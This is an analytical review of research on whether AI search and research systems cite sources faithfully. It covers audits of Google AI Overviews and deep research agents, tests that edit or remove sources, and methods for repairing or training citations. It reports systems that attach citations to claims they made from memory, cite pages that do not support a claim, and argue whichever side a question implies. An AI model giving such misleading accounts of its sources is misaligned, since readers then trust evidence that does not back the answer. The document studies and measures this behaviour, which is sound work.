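The abstract of *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* reports unfaithful behavior in "up to 57% of the citations". That figure comes from one model in one of three conditions, and it counts only cases in which the second answer repeated the original phrase. It is the share of doctored passages that the model cited, so it doesn't estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. Other writers have repeated it as a general fact, including in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which states that up to 57% of citations in current systems are post-rationalised.

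The figures for Qwen may be lower because the model, the prompt and the length of the planted phrase all differed, and because the researchers counted every case, whether or not the phrase reappeared. Their rates also ranged from 2.9% on a set of web pages to 14.8% on one set of Wikipedia questions.

The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. If a test counts any citation of such a passage, Qwen seems to follow the planted phrase in 79% to 90% of cases. But the figure is 100% without the phrase, because the researchers chose these passages from those the model had already cited. The table avoids this problem by counting only citations attached to the claim being tested.

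A moved citation is also hard to interpret. In one case, Qwen correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited the summary instead. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* acknowledges that the model may have been following its instruction to answer from the passages, since the summary now contained those words.

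Even without that objection, the experiment shows only how the model chooses a citation, not where it got the answer. Qwen could have read the article about Ledger, taken the name from it, and then picked a citation by matching words. Command R+ may have been especially prone to this, because its prompt tells it to write the answer first without citations and then again with them.

### Altering a source

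Changing a fact on the page tests more directly whether the answer relied on it. *Cited but Unused* did this, usually by changing dates. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims it could classify kept the old value and so came from the model's memory. The rate was lowest for a 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and highest for Llama 3.1 8B. It rose to 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the largest model tested.

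The models with at least 3 billion parameters cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory. They cited a passage about as readily when they hadn't used it as when they had.

The rate depends on how believable the false value is:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

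A model that reads "1816" for a modern event may reject the passage and answer from memory, even if it would have used the passage with the correct date. Small changes therefore better estimate how much a model relies on ordinary pages. The 14B model often detected the change. In about a quarter of cases, its answer included both the false value and the one from memory, along with an objection to the source.

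Editing mistakes can also inflate the rate. An early version of the test changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the right year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this roughly halved the rates.

*Cited but Unused* also reports that verification models, which check whether a passage supports a claim, could not tell claims made from memory apart from claims taken from the passages. It attributes this to models citing passages that agree with what they remember. That is true on ordinary pages, but here the researchers had removed the true value from every passage. Qwen2.5-7B gave 35 answers from memory, and none of the passages it cited contained the value it gave. A good verification model should have rejected those citations, so the result mostly shows that the ones tested were weak.

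### Removing a source

A developer can also remove the cited page and see whether the claim disappears. *The Deterministic Horizon* defines the effect of a page as

P(claim | page present) − P(claim | page removed)

where P is the probability that the model makes the claim. If it is 0.9 with the page and 0.2 without it, the page accounts for 0.7.

Removing a page to test whether the model relied on it works well when only that page contains the fact. *MuninAI* (2026) tested a research system for scientists on 50 questions that each depended on one paper. It ran the system with and without those papers, blocking internet access so that the system couldn't find them again. Without the right paper, the system generally declined to answer, but it answered some questions correctly from related papers or memory and others incorrectly.

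Removal is less informative when several pages contain the same fact. If the program removes the newspaper article about the flood, the model can take 1,200 from the blog, and the newspaper will seem to have had no effect. *Cited but Unused* found that removing one passage at a time was only slightly better than chance at identifying claims the model made from memory. Altering the value on every page avoids the problem because no page still contains the old value.

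Removing one page from a search agent's results can also change what the agent searches for next. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) accounts for this by deleting a single document from the search results and replaying the run from that point, with everything before it unchanged. Later differences are then more likely to come from the deletion, though the test needs repeating several times if the model's answers vary slightly between runs.

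For a web-research system, a developer could combine these methods:

1. Choose a number in the answer that comes from a stored page and isn't in the user's question.
2. Replace it with a nearby value everywhere the system could see it, including titles, search previews and other retrieved pages.
3. Run the system several times from the page reader onward, using the edited pages. Run it equally often with the original pages as a control.
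4. Count how often the answer has the old value, the new value, both or neither.

In the flood example, the program might change the council's 1,640 to 1,610. If the answer still gives 1,640, the program probably missed a copy of the figure, because no model would have memorized such an obscure number in training. If the answer keeps the original value of a famous date, that value more likely came from training. In *Cited but Unused*, Qwen2.5-7B kept the old value for 13.2% of the facts it could state without any passages, but for only 2.9% of the others. Even for the facts it could state without passages, it usually followed the edited passage, so a model's ability to state a fact unaided is weak evidence that it ignored the page.

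### Whether a reader should care about reliance

If the cited page fully supports the claim, the reader has the evidence they wanted and little reason to care how the model arrived at the claim. Similarly, a historian who remembers the date of a treaty may look up a reliable book and cite that, and nobody considers the footnote dishonest. Requiring a model to cite only the pages it relied on could even make answers worse, because it may rely on a blog and then find the council's report, which is the better source to cite. A model may also rely on a page and misread it, as in "2,150 people left".

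The main objection is that a model that looks for support after settling on an answer may stop at the first page that supports it, and the web is large enough to have a page supporting almost any claim. The citation would then pass the support test even if most other pages contradicted the claim. A model that forms its answer from the pages at least has a chance to correct it. The historian's footnote is trustworthy partly because a good historian would correct the date if the book gave a different one.

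Whether the model relied on the cited pages also affects how far a reader can generalise from a few checks. Suppose a reader checks five citations, finds them all correct and trusts the other fifty. That is fairly sensible if the model took its claims from the pages. But if it answered from memory and the five claims were about well-known facts, the reader has little evidence of how accurately it will report last month's figures.

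Sometimes a citation is also meant to explain a decision. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) examines legal reasoning, where a model can cite a real authority and describe it accurately even though it had no effect on the model's verdict. Someone who wants to appeal needs to know what the verdict depended on, and checking that the authority exists and supports the verdict doesn't show that.

A reader who has opened the cited page and judged it a good source for a single factual claim gains little from knowing whether the model relied on it. The developer has much more reason to measure reliance, because most readers won't open the page and only the developer can edit the sources and rerun the system.

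## How often citations support their claims in current systems

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that citations in AI search engines were often inaccurate. Later estimates of the share of claims or citations that are supported range from 17% to 89%. Some of that range reflects real differences between systems, but much of it comes from the questions researchers asked, the units they counted and what they accepted as support.

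### Long research reports

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026) compared 14 models, each running as a research agent with web search. The agents wrote cited reports in response to queries from DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp, a hard test for browsing agents. A program then paired each sentence with every page it cited and checked whether the link opened. A judge model assessed whether the page was on the sentence's subject and whether it supported the sentence's facts. The table shows seven of the models.

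| Model | Link opens | Page is on the subject | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between 39% and 77% of citations passed the last check, which tests whether the page contains the claim. A working link to a page on the right subject is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim. GPT-5.4 had almost no dead links, but fewer than half of its citations passed the last check. The three open models did worse on the whole task, producing a report with valid citations for only 17% to 40% of the queries.

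Several of the rules push these percentages down. An uncertain verdict counted as a failure. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any that the model had taken from other pages. It also judged each cited page separately, so a sentence that needs two pages for full support fails twice. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts but give no error rate. Leung and colleagues found that judge models often reject good citations.

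The number of queries per model is also unclear. The paper describes 130 queries, but each model's completion rate is a multiple of one thirtieth. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, completed 83.3%, which is 25 out of 30 but isn't a whole number of queries out of 130. Each model was probably tested on about 30. The commercial models still produced many citations (GPT-5 Mini's reports contained 1,272 cited statements), but these come from few reports, and mistakes in the same report are likely to be related.

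### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also limited how many tool calls an agent could make, where a tool call is typically one search or one page fetch. The table shows the share of citations whose page supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
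| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper reports an average fall in pass rate of about 42%, but this figure is in percentage points. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell by 62 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 22. In relative terms, GPT-5.4 lost 79% of its original pass rate and Opus lost 28%. More than half of GPT-5.4's fall came between 2 and 10 calls. Its rate then declined slowly until it dropped again at 150 calls. Opus's rate fell gradually up to 50 calls and then changed little.

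The paper doesn't give the number of citations behind each percentage, and some of these numbers may be tiny. At two calls, GPT-5.4's rate of 78.6% could come from as few as 14 citations (11 passing), and Opus's rate from as few as 5 (4 passing). With 14 citations, the 95% interval around 78.6% runs from about 52% to 92%. GPT-5.4's fall is large enough that it would still be clear with that much uncertainty. For Opus, the steady decline across settings is more convincing than the difference between the first and last rows.

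Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, because an agent that has read more pages has more facts to mix up. This fits the finding by Hirsch and colleagues that most errors occur at the stages that combine pages. But the experiment by Onweller and colleagues didn't hold the claims constant. After two tool calls, an agent has little to report and may write a few simple sentences close to its sources, while an agent with 150 calls can attempt more specific claims, which are easier to get wrong. The result also doesn't show that two calls are best, because a report can have good citations and still miss most of the answer.

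A comparison of commercial products suggests the opposite. In *DeepTRACE*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues put 303 questions to ordinary AI search engines and to deep research agents, which search for longer. They collected the answers from several companies' websites in August 2025, and GPT-5 judged whether each cited page supported the statement that cited it.

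| Company | Citations with support, ordinary search | Citations with support, deep research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5) | 31.4% | 79.1% |
| You.com | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity | 49.0% | 58.0% |
| Microsoft | 65.8% | 62.1% |

In three of the four pairs, the deep research product cited more accurately than its counterpart. A system can therefore search longer without citing less accurately, but the table doesn't refute the overload explanation, because the products differ in more than the number of searches. The number of sources doesn't reliably predict citation accuracy either. ARI, another research agent from You.com, listed about 199 sources per answer, and 39.3% of its citations supported their claims, while OpenAI's agent listed about 18 sources.

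The abstract of *DeepTRACE* gives a range of 40% to 80% for deep research, which leaves out ARI's 39.3% and the 31.4% for GPT-5's ordinary search. The judge's verdicts correlated only moderately with people's (0.62 on 100 checks). About 15% of the pages couldn't be fetched, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded them instead of counting them as failures.

The reported share of relevant statements with no support in any listed source ranged from 12.5% for OpenAI's agent to 97.5% for Perplexity's. These figures need more caution because, for three of the seven systems in that table, the share of relevant statements and the share of unsupported ones add up to exactly 100%, although the two are separate measurements. That may be a mistake in the table.

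More than half of the 303 questions were about contested subjects. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues called an answer one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for each side. Among the ordinary search engines, between 49% and 90% of answers were one-sided. Among the deep research agents, the figure was 55% for OpenAI's, 95% for Microsoft's and zero for ARI. Many of the questions invite one-sided answers, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" But when the researchers asked OpenAI's agent about one debate twice, wording the question to favor a different side each time, it argued for whichever side the question implied. Every citation in such an answer could be correct, so a test of whether citations support their claims wouldn't detect that the answer was one-sided.

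### Google's AI Overviews

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, carried out the largest of these audits, and the source of the one-in-nine figure that Petrova reported. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026 they ran 55,393 trending searches, of which 7,583 produced an AI Overview. A model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into single facts and compared each with the full text of all the pages that the overview cited. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support:

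- No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims.
- A cited page contradicted 2.7%. One overview had the Artemis II mission orbiting the Moon, while the cited text described a loop around it without entering orbit.
- The cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

The judge seems to have been accurate. It agreed with human labels on 98 of 100 verdicts and was too lenient on the other two. More of the error came from how the cited pages were collected. The researchers didn't collect social media and video pages, which overviews often cite. If those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Pages with weather forecasts had also changed by the time the program saved them. Only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, but many of the claims that failed were probably accurate when Google displayed them.

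However, a claim passed if any page cited anywhere in the overview supported it, even if the link beside the claim led to a different page. The extraction step also missed about one fact in six, and nobody knows whether the missing facts had better or worse support than the rest. The 11% figure is probably somewhat higher than the share of facts that the cited pages as a group fail to support, but probably lower than the share that the nearest linked page fails to support.

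An analysis for *The New York Times* produced a far worse figure. The newspaper asked Oumi, a startup whose products include a claim-checking model, to test AI Overviews with SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions from OpenAI. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google used Gemini 2, and again in February 2026, after it had switched to Gemini 3. According to the article, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose sources didn't fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%.

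Links can do little to help a reader correct a wrong answer. Google's overview said the Bob Marley Museum in Kingston opened in 1987, but it opened in 1986. The overview cited a Facebook post that didn't mention the opening, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A reader who opened all three could have learnt that something was wrong, but not which year was right.

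The newspaper describes the 37% and 56% as shares of correct answers, but by Oumi's own account they are shares of all answers in the comparison. Webb (2026) explains in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* that the comparison used only the 158 questions with usable results from both rounds. As shares of correct answers, the figures would be about 42% and 60%. The full February sample of 1,609 answers gives 57%, so the newspaper's later figure is still close to right. With 158 answers per round, the margin of error for the 19-point rise is about 11 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

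Google called the study flawed, and its spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. The wrong answers bear on Oumi's accuracy figure but not on its support figure, because whether a page contains a claim doesn't depend on the benchmark's answer key. Webb replies that Gemini scores about the same on Google's corrected version of the questions, which answers this objection but not the one about typical searches. The second objection is stronger because OpenAI chose SimpleQA questions that at least one model had got wrong, as The Decoder notes in *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Obscure facts are probably harder to find a good source for, so the support figure may not hold for everyday searches.

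Oumi's rule for support was also stricter than Xu and colleagues'. Many of Google's links jump to a particular passage. Oumi kept only overviews in which every link did this, and compared the claims with those passages instead of the whole page, so a claim failed even if the missing fact was in the next paragraph. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may have used text outside the passages.

### From claims to whole answers

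An 11% failure rate and a 56% failure rate look incompatible, but one is a share of claims and the other a share of answers. A single unsupported claim is enough to make an answer "not fully supported". If each claim fails with a probability of 11%, an answer with seven claims has a

1 − 0.89⁷ = 56%

chance of at least one failure. The match seems to settle the matter. It depends, however, on three assumptions: that answers contain seven claims, that failures are independent, and that the two studies would have judged the same claim alike. The published figures allow a check.

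| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per answer | 12.9 | 3.0 |
| Claims without support | 11% | 33% |
| Answers with at least one such claim, if failures are independent | 78% | 70% |
| Answers with at least one such claim, observed | 58% | 52% to 61% |

Neither study had seven claims per answer, so the match is a coincidence. Oumi's observed rate is a range because Webb doesn't report how many of the incorrect answers were fully supported.

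The independence assumption also fails. In both studies, fewer answers contained a failure than the formula predicts, because failures cluster. For example, ten unsupported figures can all appear in one overview about the weather, with none in nine overviews on other subjects. Variation in length also slightly lowers the share of answers with a failure, since short answers have few chances to fail. In Xu and colleagues' sample, 42% of overviews were fully supported, and 3% had support for fewer than half of their claims.

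The two studies roughly agree on the failure rate per answer but differ by a factor of three on the rate per claim. An answer fails if even one of its claims is unsupported, so the rate per answer is nearly always worse than the rate per claim. This makes the rate per answer a poor measure for long reports. If each claim had a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, 63% of reports with 100 claims would fail.

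### Health questions

The most recent of these audits is *Does the Citation Matter?* by Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026). Between 16 and 18 September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, and nearly all of them produced an AI Overview. They used HallOumi, a public model from Oumi and the predecessor of the one in the newspaper's analysis, to check whether the citations supported the statements. It rated 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could check as supported.

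HallOumi was too strict. On 100 statements that people also labelled, it disagreed with them 19 times, and in 16 of those cases the people thought that the page did support the statement. They accepted 67 statements and HallOumi accepted 54. That gives a sensitivity of 51/67 = 0.76 and a specificity of 30/33 = 0.91, and the correction formula for judge error then gives

(0.471 + 0.91 − 1) / (0.76 + 0.91 − 1) = 57%

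which matches the published estimate of 56.7%. Because it depends on only 100 labelled statements, the 95% interval runs from 45% to 69%.

The 57% covers only statements that had a citation. Another 4,996 factual statements had none. Counting these as failures, as citation recall does, lowers the share of supported statements to about 40%. One unsupported statement was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head. None of the cited pages contained that advice.

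Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria that doctors had written for each question. For some questions, the doctors had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22% of the overviews for those questions made such a claim. The share of supported statements had almost no correlation (0.01) with the score for accuracy and completeness, and overviews with no sources scored about as well as the others.

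One possible reason is that Gemini writes much of the answer from memory and then looks for pages that agree. The researchers couldn't test this because they didn't have Gemini's answers without search. Measurement error may also hide a weak connection, given how often the judge was wrong. On shorter questions, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.06. Either way, readers can't assume that a well-supported overview gives good medical advice.

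### Two earlier tests with news

Figures from two 2025 studies of news still circulate widely, but neither study gives a separate rate for how often a cited page supports a claim. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave each of eight AI search tools excerpts from the same 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the first three results.

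The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, according to Fortune (2025). eWeek reported error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Some tools invented links, and others cited copies of the article on other sites. The queries tested whether a tool could trace a text to its origin, which is useful for a research system. A tool that fails this test may still cite correctly when it starts from a page it has retrieved, so the result doesn't show that 60% of AI citations are wrong.

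In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published a much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and serious sourcing problems in 31%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing, according to the EBU's press release (2025).

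The study's use of human experts is a strength, but its sourcing category is broad. It includes missing, misleading and incorrect attributions as well as claims that the cited source doesn't support, so the 31% doesn't show how often a cited page fails to support a claim. The figures, from October 2025, are also getting old, though Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on them in July 2026.

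### Why the figures are so far apart

| Study | What the researchers tested | What they counted | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 commercial models as research agents, 2026 | One sentence with one cited page | A language model | 39% to 77% supported |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | AI search and deep research products, August 2025 | One statement with one cited page | GPT-5 | 31% to 79% supported |
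| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, trending searches, spring 2026 | One fact with all cited pages | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 89% supported |
| Webb | AI Overviews, hard factual questions, February 2026 | One claim with the linked passages | HallOumi++ | 67% supported |
| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, health questions, September 2026 | One cited statement with its cited pages | HallOumi, corrected | 57% supported |
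| EBU | Four assistants, news questions, 2025 | One whole answer | Journalists | 31% with serious sourcing problems |
| Columbia Journalism Review | Eight AI search tools, early 2025 | One request to identify an article | The article's real details | More than 60% wrong |

Measured support for health claims depends heavily on the method. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, their best result for any subject, while Agnoli and colleagues found it for 57% about five months later. The difference in questions is a more plausible explanation than a decline that large in Google's system, though Google may have changed the system in between. Xu and colleagues' figure comes from only 74 overviews, all for searches that were trending at the time. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench questions, which average 44 words and often describe a patient's particular situation, which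 a general web page won't address.

The two groups also checked claims against different sets of pages. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, about eight on average, while Agnoli and colleagues accepted it only from the pages cited for the statement being checked. The difference can be large, since Zhan and colleagues found that another page the system retrieved often supports a failed claim. The two tests that judge every cited page separately are stricter still, and they have the lowest results.

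Results also depend on how finely a study divides answers into claims. Oumi counted about three claims per overview and Xu and colleagues about thirteen. SimpleQA answers are probably shorter, which may explain part of the difference, but Webb describes a judge that worked sentence by sentence, which is a stricter test than checking single facts. The studies also treat doubtful cases differently. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if the page implied it in vaguer terms, which added 4.4 points to their result, while Onweller and colleagues counted uncertainty as failure.

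The best single estimate for a particular use comes from the study that most resembles it. About nine in ten facts in a Google summary about a popular subject have support somewhere among the linked pages. A given citation in a long AI-written report seems to have between a one-in-three and a four-in-five chance of supporting its claim, depending on the system.

Those odds may have improved, because neither of the deep research audits includes a model released since mid-2026. But newer models haven't always cited better. In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 beat its successor by 23 points and GPT-5.2 beat GPT-5.4 by 11. Oumi found that Google's change from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 made the answers more accurate and their citations worse. A model with more built-in knowledge can answer more questions correctly without a good source, so its accuracy can improve even if its citations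 don't.

### Whether readers open citations, and what citations do to trust

Citations can protect readers only if somebody checks them, and in surveys a substantial minority of people say they do. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, as reported by Press Gazette, found that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original sources. The share ranges from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) gives a lower figure for ChatGPT users, one in four. For AI answers in search results, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* found that a third of people in six countries say they consistently click through, while 28% say they rarely or never do.

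A much lower figure, 4%, also comes from the *Digital News Report 2026*. iMEdD Lab explains that it is a share of all respondents, most of whom don't use chatbots for news. About 10% do, and 42% of 10% is roughly 4%, so the two figures agree. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* puts the 4% next to the 44% of active users who trust AI-generated news. As with "2,150 people left", both numbers are genuine but count different groups. The shares of users who trust the answers and who click are about equal, but a reader comparing 44% with 4% could easily conclude that ten times as many users trust the answers as check them.

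These are all self-reports, and people may exaggerate how careful they are. Studies of behavior are less encouraging. Agnoli and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center analysis as finding that users rarely check an AI Overview against its sources. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. That experiment doesn't show how often people open the citations, but it suggests that many are content with the summary.

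In the reports that Onweller and colleagues tested, 81% to 96% of the commercial models' citations led to a page on the right subject, but only 39% to 77% passed the fact check. A reader who checks only a page's topic will therefore accept many bad citations. To catch them, the reader has to look for the specific fact, which is slow when the citation links to the top of a long page.

Citations influence even readers who never open them. Agnoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues (2025) in which people trusted a model's answers more when the answers included citations. The name of the source seems to matter too. In a survey that Reeves (2026) describes in *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, people's trust in an AI answer depended on which news brands it cited.

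A website's good reputation is some evidence that a cited page is reliable, but poor evidence that the page contains the claim. Xu and colleagues compared the credibility of the websites cited in overviews with the share of supported claims and found the two largely independent.

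## Correcting unsupported claims and training models to cite better

Few readers check that a cited page supports the claim, so a research system should repair unsupported claims before it shows the answer. It can search again, narrow the claim to what a page supports, change the citation, or delete the claim. Developers can also train the model to make fewer unsupported claims.

### Four repairs for one faulty sentence

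Suppose a draft about the flood includes the sentence "1,640 people left, most of them by bus (P101)". P101, the newspaper article, contains neither claim. The figure is in the council's report, P102, and no stored page mentions buses.

| Repair | Result | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Change the citation | "1,640 people left (P102)" | If the program moves the citation for the whole sentence, the council seems to vouch for the buses |
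| Narrow the claim | "1,640 of the 2,150 people ordered to leave did so (P102)" | The narrower claim may no longer answer the question |
| Search again | The bus company's website has a passenger count: "About 300 people left by bus (P104)" | A search for "most people left by bus" may find a page that repeats a rumour |
| Delete | The words about buses disappear | They may have been true |

Changing the citation or searching again can attach a page to a claim the model wrote without a source, because both methods start with the model's sentence and look for a page to match it. Narrowing the claim is safer because the new wording comes from the page. Deleting it adds no citation, but a system that deletes claims freely can get a perfect citation score with an almost empty report.

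The risk of citing a page that doesn't support the claim is greatest when a model has to add citations but can neither search nor remove anything. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of what makes search agents cite one document over another, used a repair prompt for answers without a valid citation. The prompt told the model to keep the substance of the draft and cite only pages it had already retrieved. If a claim in the draft came from memory, this instruction pushes the model to cite whichever page looks closest. The GPT models in the main runs never needed the prompt, but Grok needed it for 121 of 219 answers.

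Models can correct their unsupported claims when shown the relevant evidence. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a Qwen model made unsupported final claims in 33 of 512 cases. It corrected all 33 after seeing evidence that ruled the claim out, and none after a response that contained no information. So a second pass that only asks the model to look again would probably correct few claims.

### RARR and a 2026 successor

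An early system for repairing finished text came from Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*. It worked on passages that a model had written without citing anything:

1. A model writes questions that cover everything in the passage that needs checking.
2. The program puts each question to Google Search, fetches five pages and keeps the most relevant four-sentence extract.
3. A model decides whether the passage and the extract imply the same answer to the question.
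4. If they don't, a model edits the passage as little as possible to make it agree. The program rejects very large edits.

Human raters then judged what share of sentences the extracts fully supported. The share rose from 35% to 43% for answers to factual questions, from 25% to 32% for step-by-step reasoning and from 13% to 28% for replies in a conversation. At least 90% of the passages kept their original intent. An older editing model, EFEC, reached 48% on the factual questions but preserved the intent of only 16% of the passages, often because it cut them down to one sentence. The paper notes that an editor could score 100% by replacing the passage with a retrieved document. A repair method therefore also needs a score for how much of the original it keeps.

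RARR uses questions as search queries. One passage claimed that California produces the most peaches. When the researchers searched for that sentence, they found an article that agreed. Searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" led to a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California. In the flood example, the system should therefore search for "How did people leave the town?" without mentioning buses.

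Some of RARR's edits made the text worse. In one passage it replaced NBC with MeTV as the network that had aired a 1980s television series, because it had found a page about reruns. In another passage it correctly changed Homer Simpson's five fingers to four, then left in place the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand. It also tended to keep claims it had found no support for.

*AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can also delete unsupported claims. It checks citations to page numbers in scanned documents such as forms, letters and reports, judging each citation only by the text and image of the cited page. If that page doesn't support the claim, the system looks up to two pages in either direction. It moves the citation if it finds support there and otherwise deletes the claim. If the text and image clearly conflict, the system keeps the claim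 and flags it.

The researchers tested this on 928 claims with planted errors, of which only 34% had a correct citation. After the repairs, 87% to 90% of the citations were correct, depending on the model, and about 92% of the correct claims remained. An adapted version of RARR reached 37% correct citations, mainly because it rarely reacted to a wrong page number. CiteFix, which can move citations but can't delete claims, reached 50%.

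AtomCite was weaker at moving citations. When tested on errors that models had made naturally, it acted on at least 97% of them, but when it had to move a citation, it chose the right page only 51% to 59% of the time. Qian and colleagues warn that this kind of repair can attach a plausible page to a fabricated claim. A web-research system should therefore test a moved citation again, as if it were new.

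### Choosing the passages before writing

Correcting claims afterwards is unnecessary if the model starts from the evidence. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) had a model copy relevant passages from the sources, group them into a plan with one group per sentence, and write each sentence from its group. The passages in that group become the sentence's citation. The program drops any passage it can't find word for word in the source.

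They compared this method with ordinary prompting, in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. Both methods used Google's Gemini, and people judged the results.

| Task and measure | Passages first | Citing while writing |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions: sentences fully supported | 94.4% | 87.6% |
| Answering questions: time to check | 35 seconds | 59 seconds |
| Summarising several articles: sentences fully supported | 79.9% | 89.3% |
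| Summarising several articles: time to check | 22 seconds | 47 seconds |

Summaries scored lower partly because the test was harder, since a few short passages are less likely than a whole article to contain every detail of a sentence. About 42% of the 109 sentences that failed were partially supported, and the missing details were usually in the same source sentence as the selected passage or in the next one. The model could see the text around the selected passages while writing and sometimes used it. Storing a little more context with each snippet would presumably fix many of these cases. The method is slower and needs more computation than writing in one go, because each step is a separate call to the model.

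### Rewarding the citations a model relied on

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned the removal test from the section on reliance into a training signal that needs no human labels. The model cites numbered sentences in a long document. For a statement r, a document C and the cited sentences E,

reward = log P(r | E alone) − log P(r | C without E)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the statement. Suppose the model gives "1,640 people left" a probability of 0.8 when it sees only the council's sentence, and 0.1 when it sees everything else. Citing that sentence earns log(0.8/0.1), or about 2.1 with natural logarithms. A citation to the council's paragraph on drainage would earn a negative reward, because the claim becomes unlikely with that paragraph alone and stays likely without it.

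The model proposed ten sets of citations for each statement, with many duplicates, and the program kept the set with the highest reward. On a benchmark of long documents, this raised citation F1, which combines recall and precision, from 73.8 to 77.5. The researchers then trained the model on 2,000 examples to prefer the chosen citations to its original ones. The trained model scored 77.9 without proposing alternatives and 79.1 when it proposed them. The accuracy of its answers hardly changed.

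Like the removal test, the formula works poorly when one page copies another. Citing only the newspaper for the figure of 1,200 gets a low score because the blog also gives that figure. Citing both scores higher, which rewards the model for listing a copy beside its original. If the model knows a fact from memory, removing the page makes little difference, so even a good citation scores poorly.

The chosen citations were also slightly longer than the originals, and a model trained on them directly learned the shortcut of citing more text. Its F1 on one set of questions fell from 64.1 before training to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues then padded the originals with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer separated good examples from bad ones, and F1 rose to 71.5. Training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 brought the long citations back and lowered F1 to 64.4.

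*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a four-billion-parameter model on academic text with a simpler signal. The model searches for the source of a passage and earns a reward only if it picks the paper that the passage's author cited. This is easy to score, but the model earns nothing for finding another paper that supports the passage equally well.

### Why rewarding correct answers is not enough

These are special cases of reinforcement learning, a common way to train search agents. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score depends only on whether the final answer is right, the citations don't affect it.

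Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with four answers that all give the year 1945. The first cites two independent pages, the second cites three copies of the same report, the third ignores a page that contradicts it, and the fourth cites such a page as support. All four earn full marks, so training does not favor the first. Only a third of the correct answers from the search assistant Yuanbao passed every check on their evidence.

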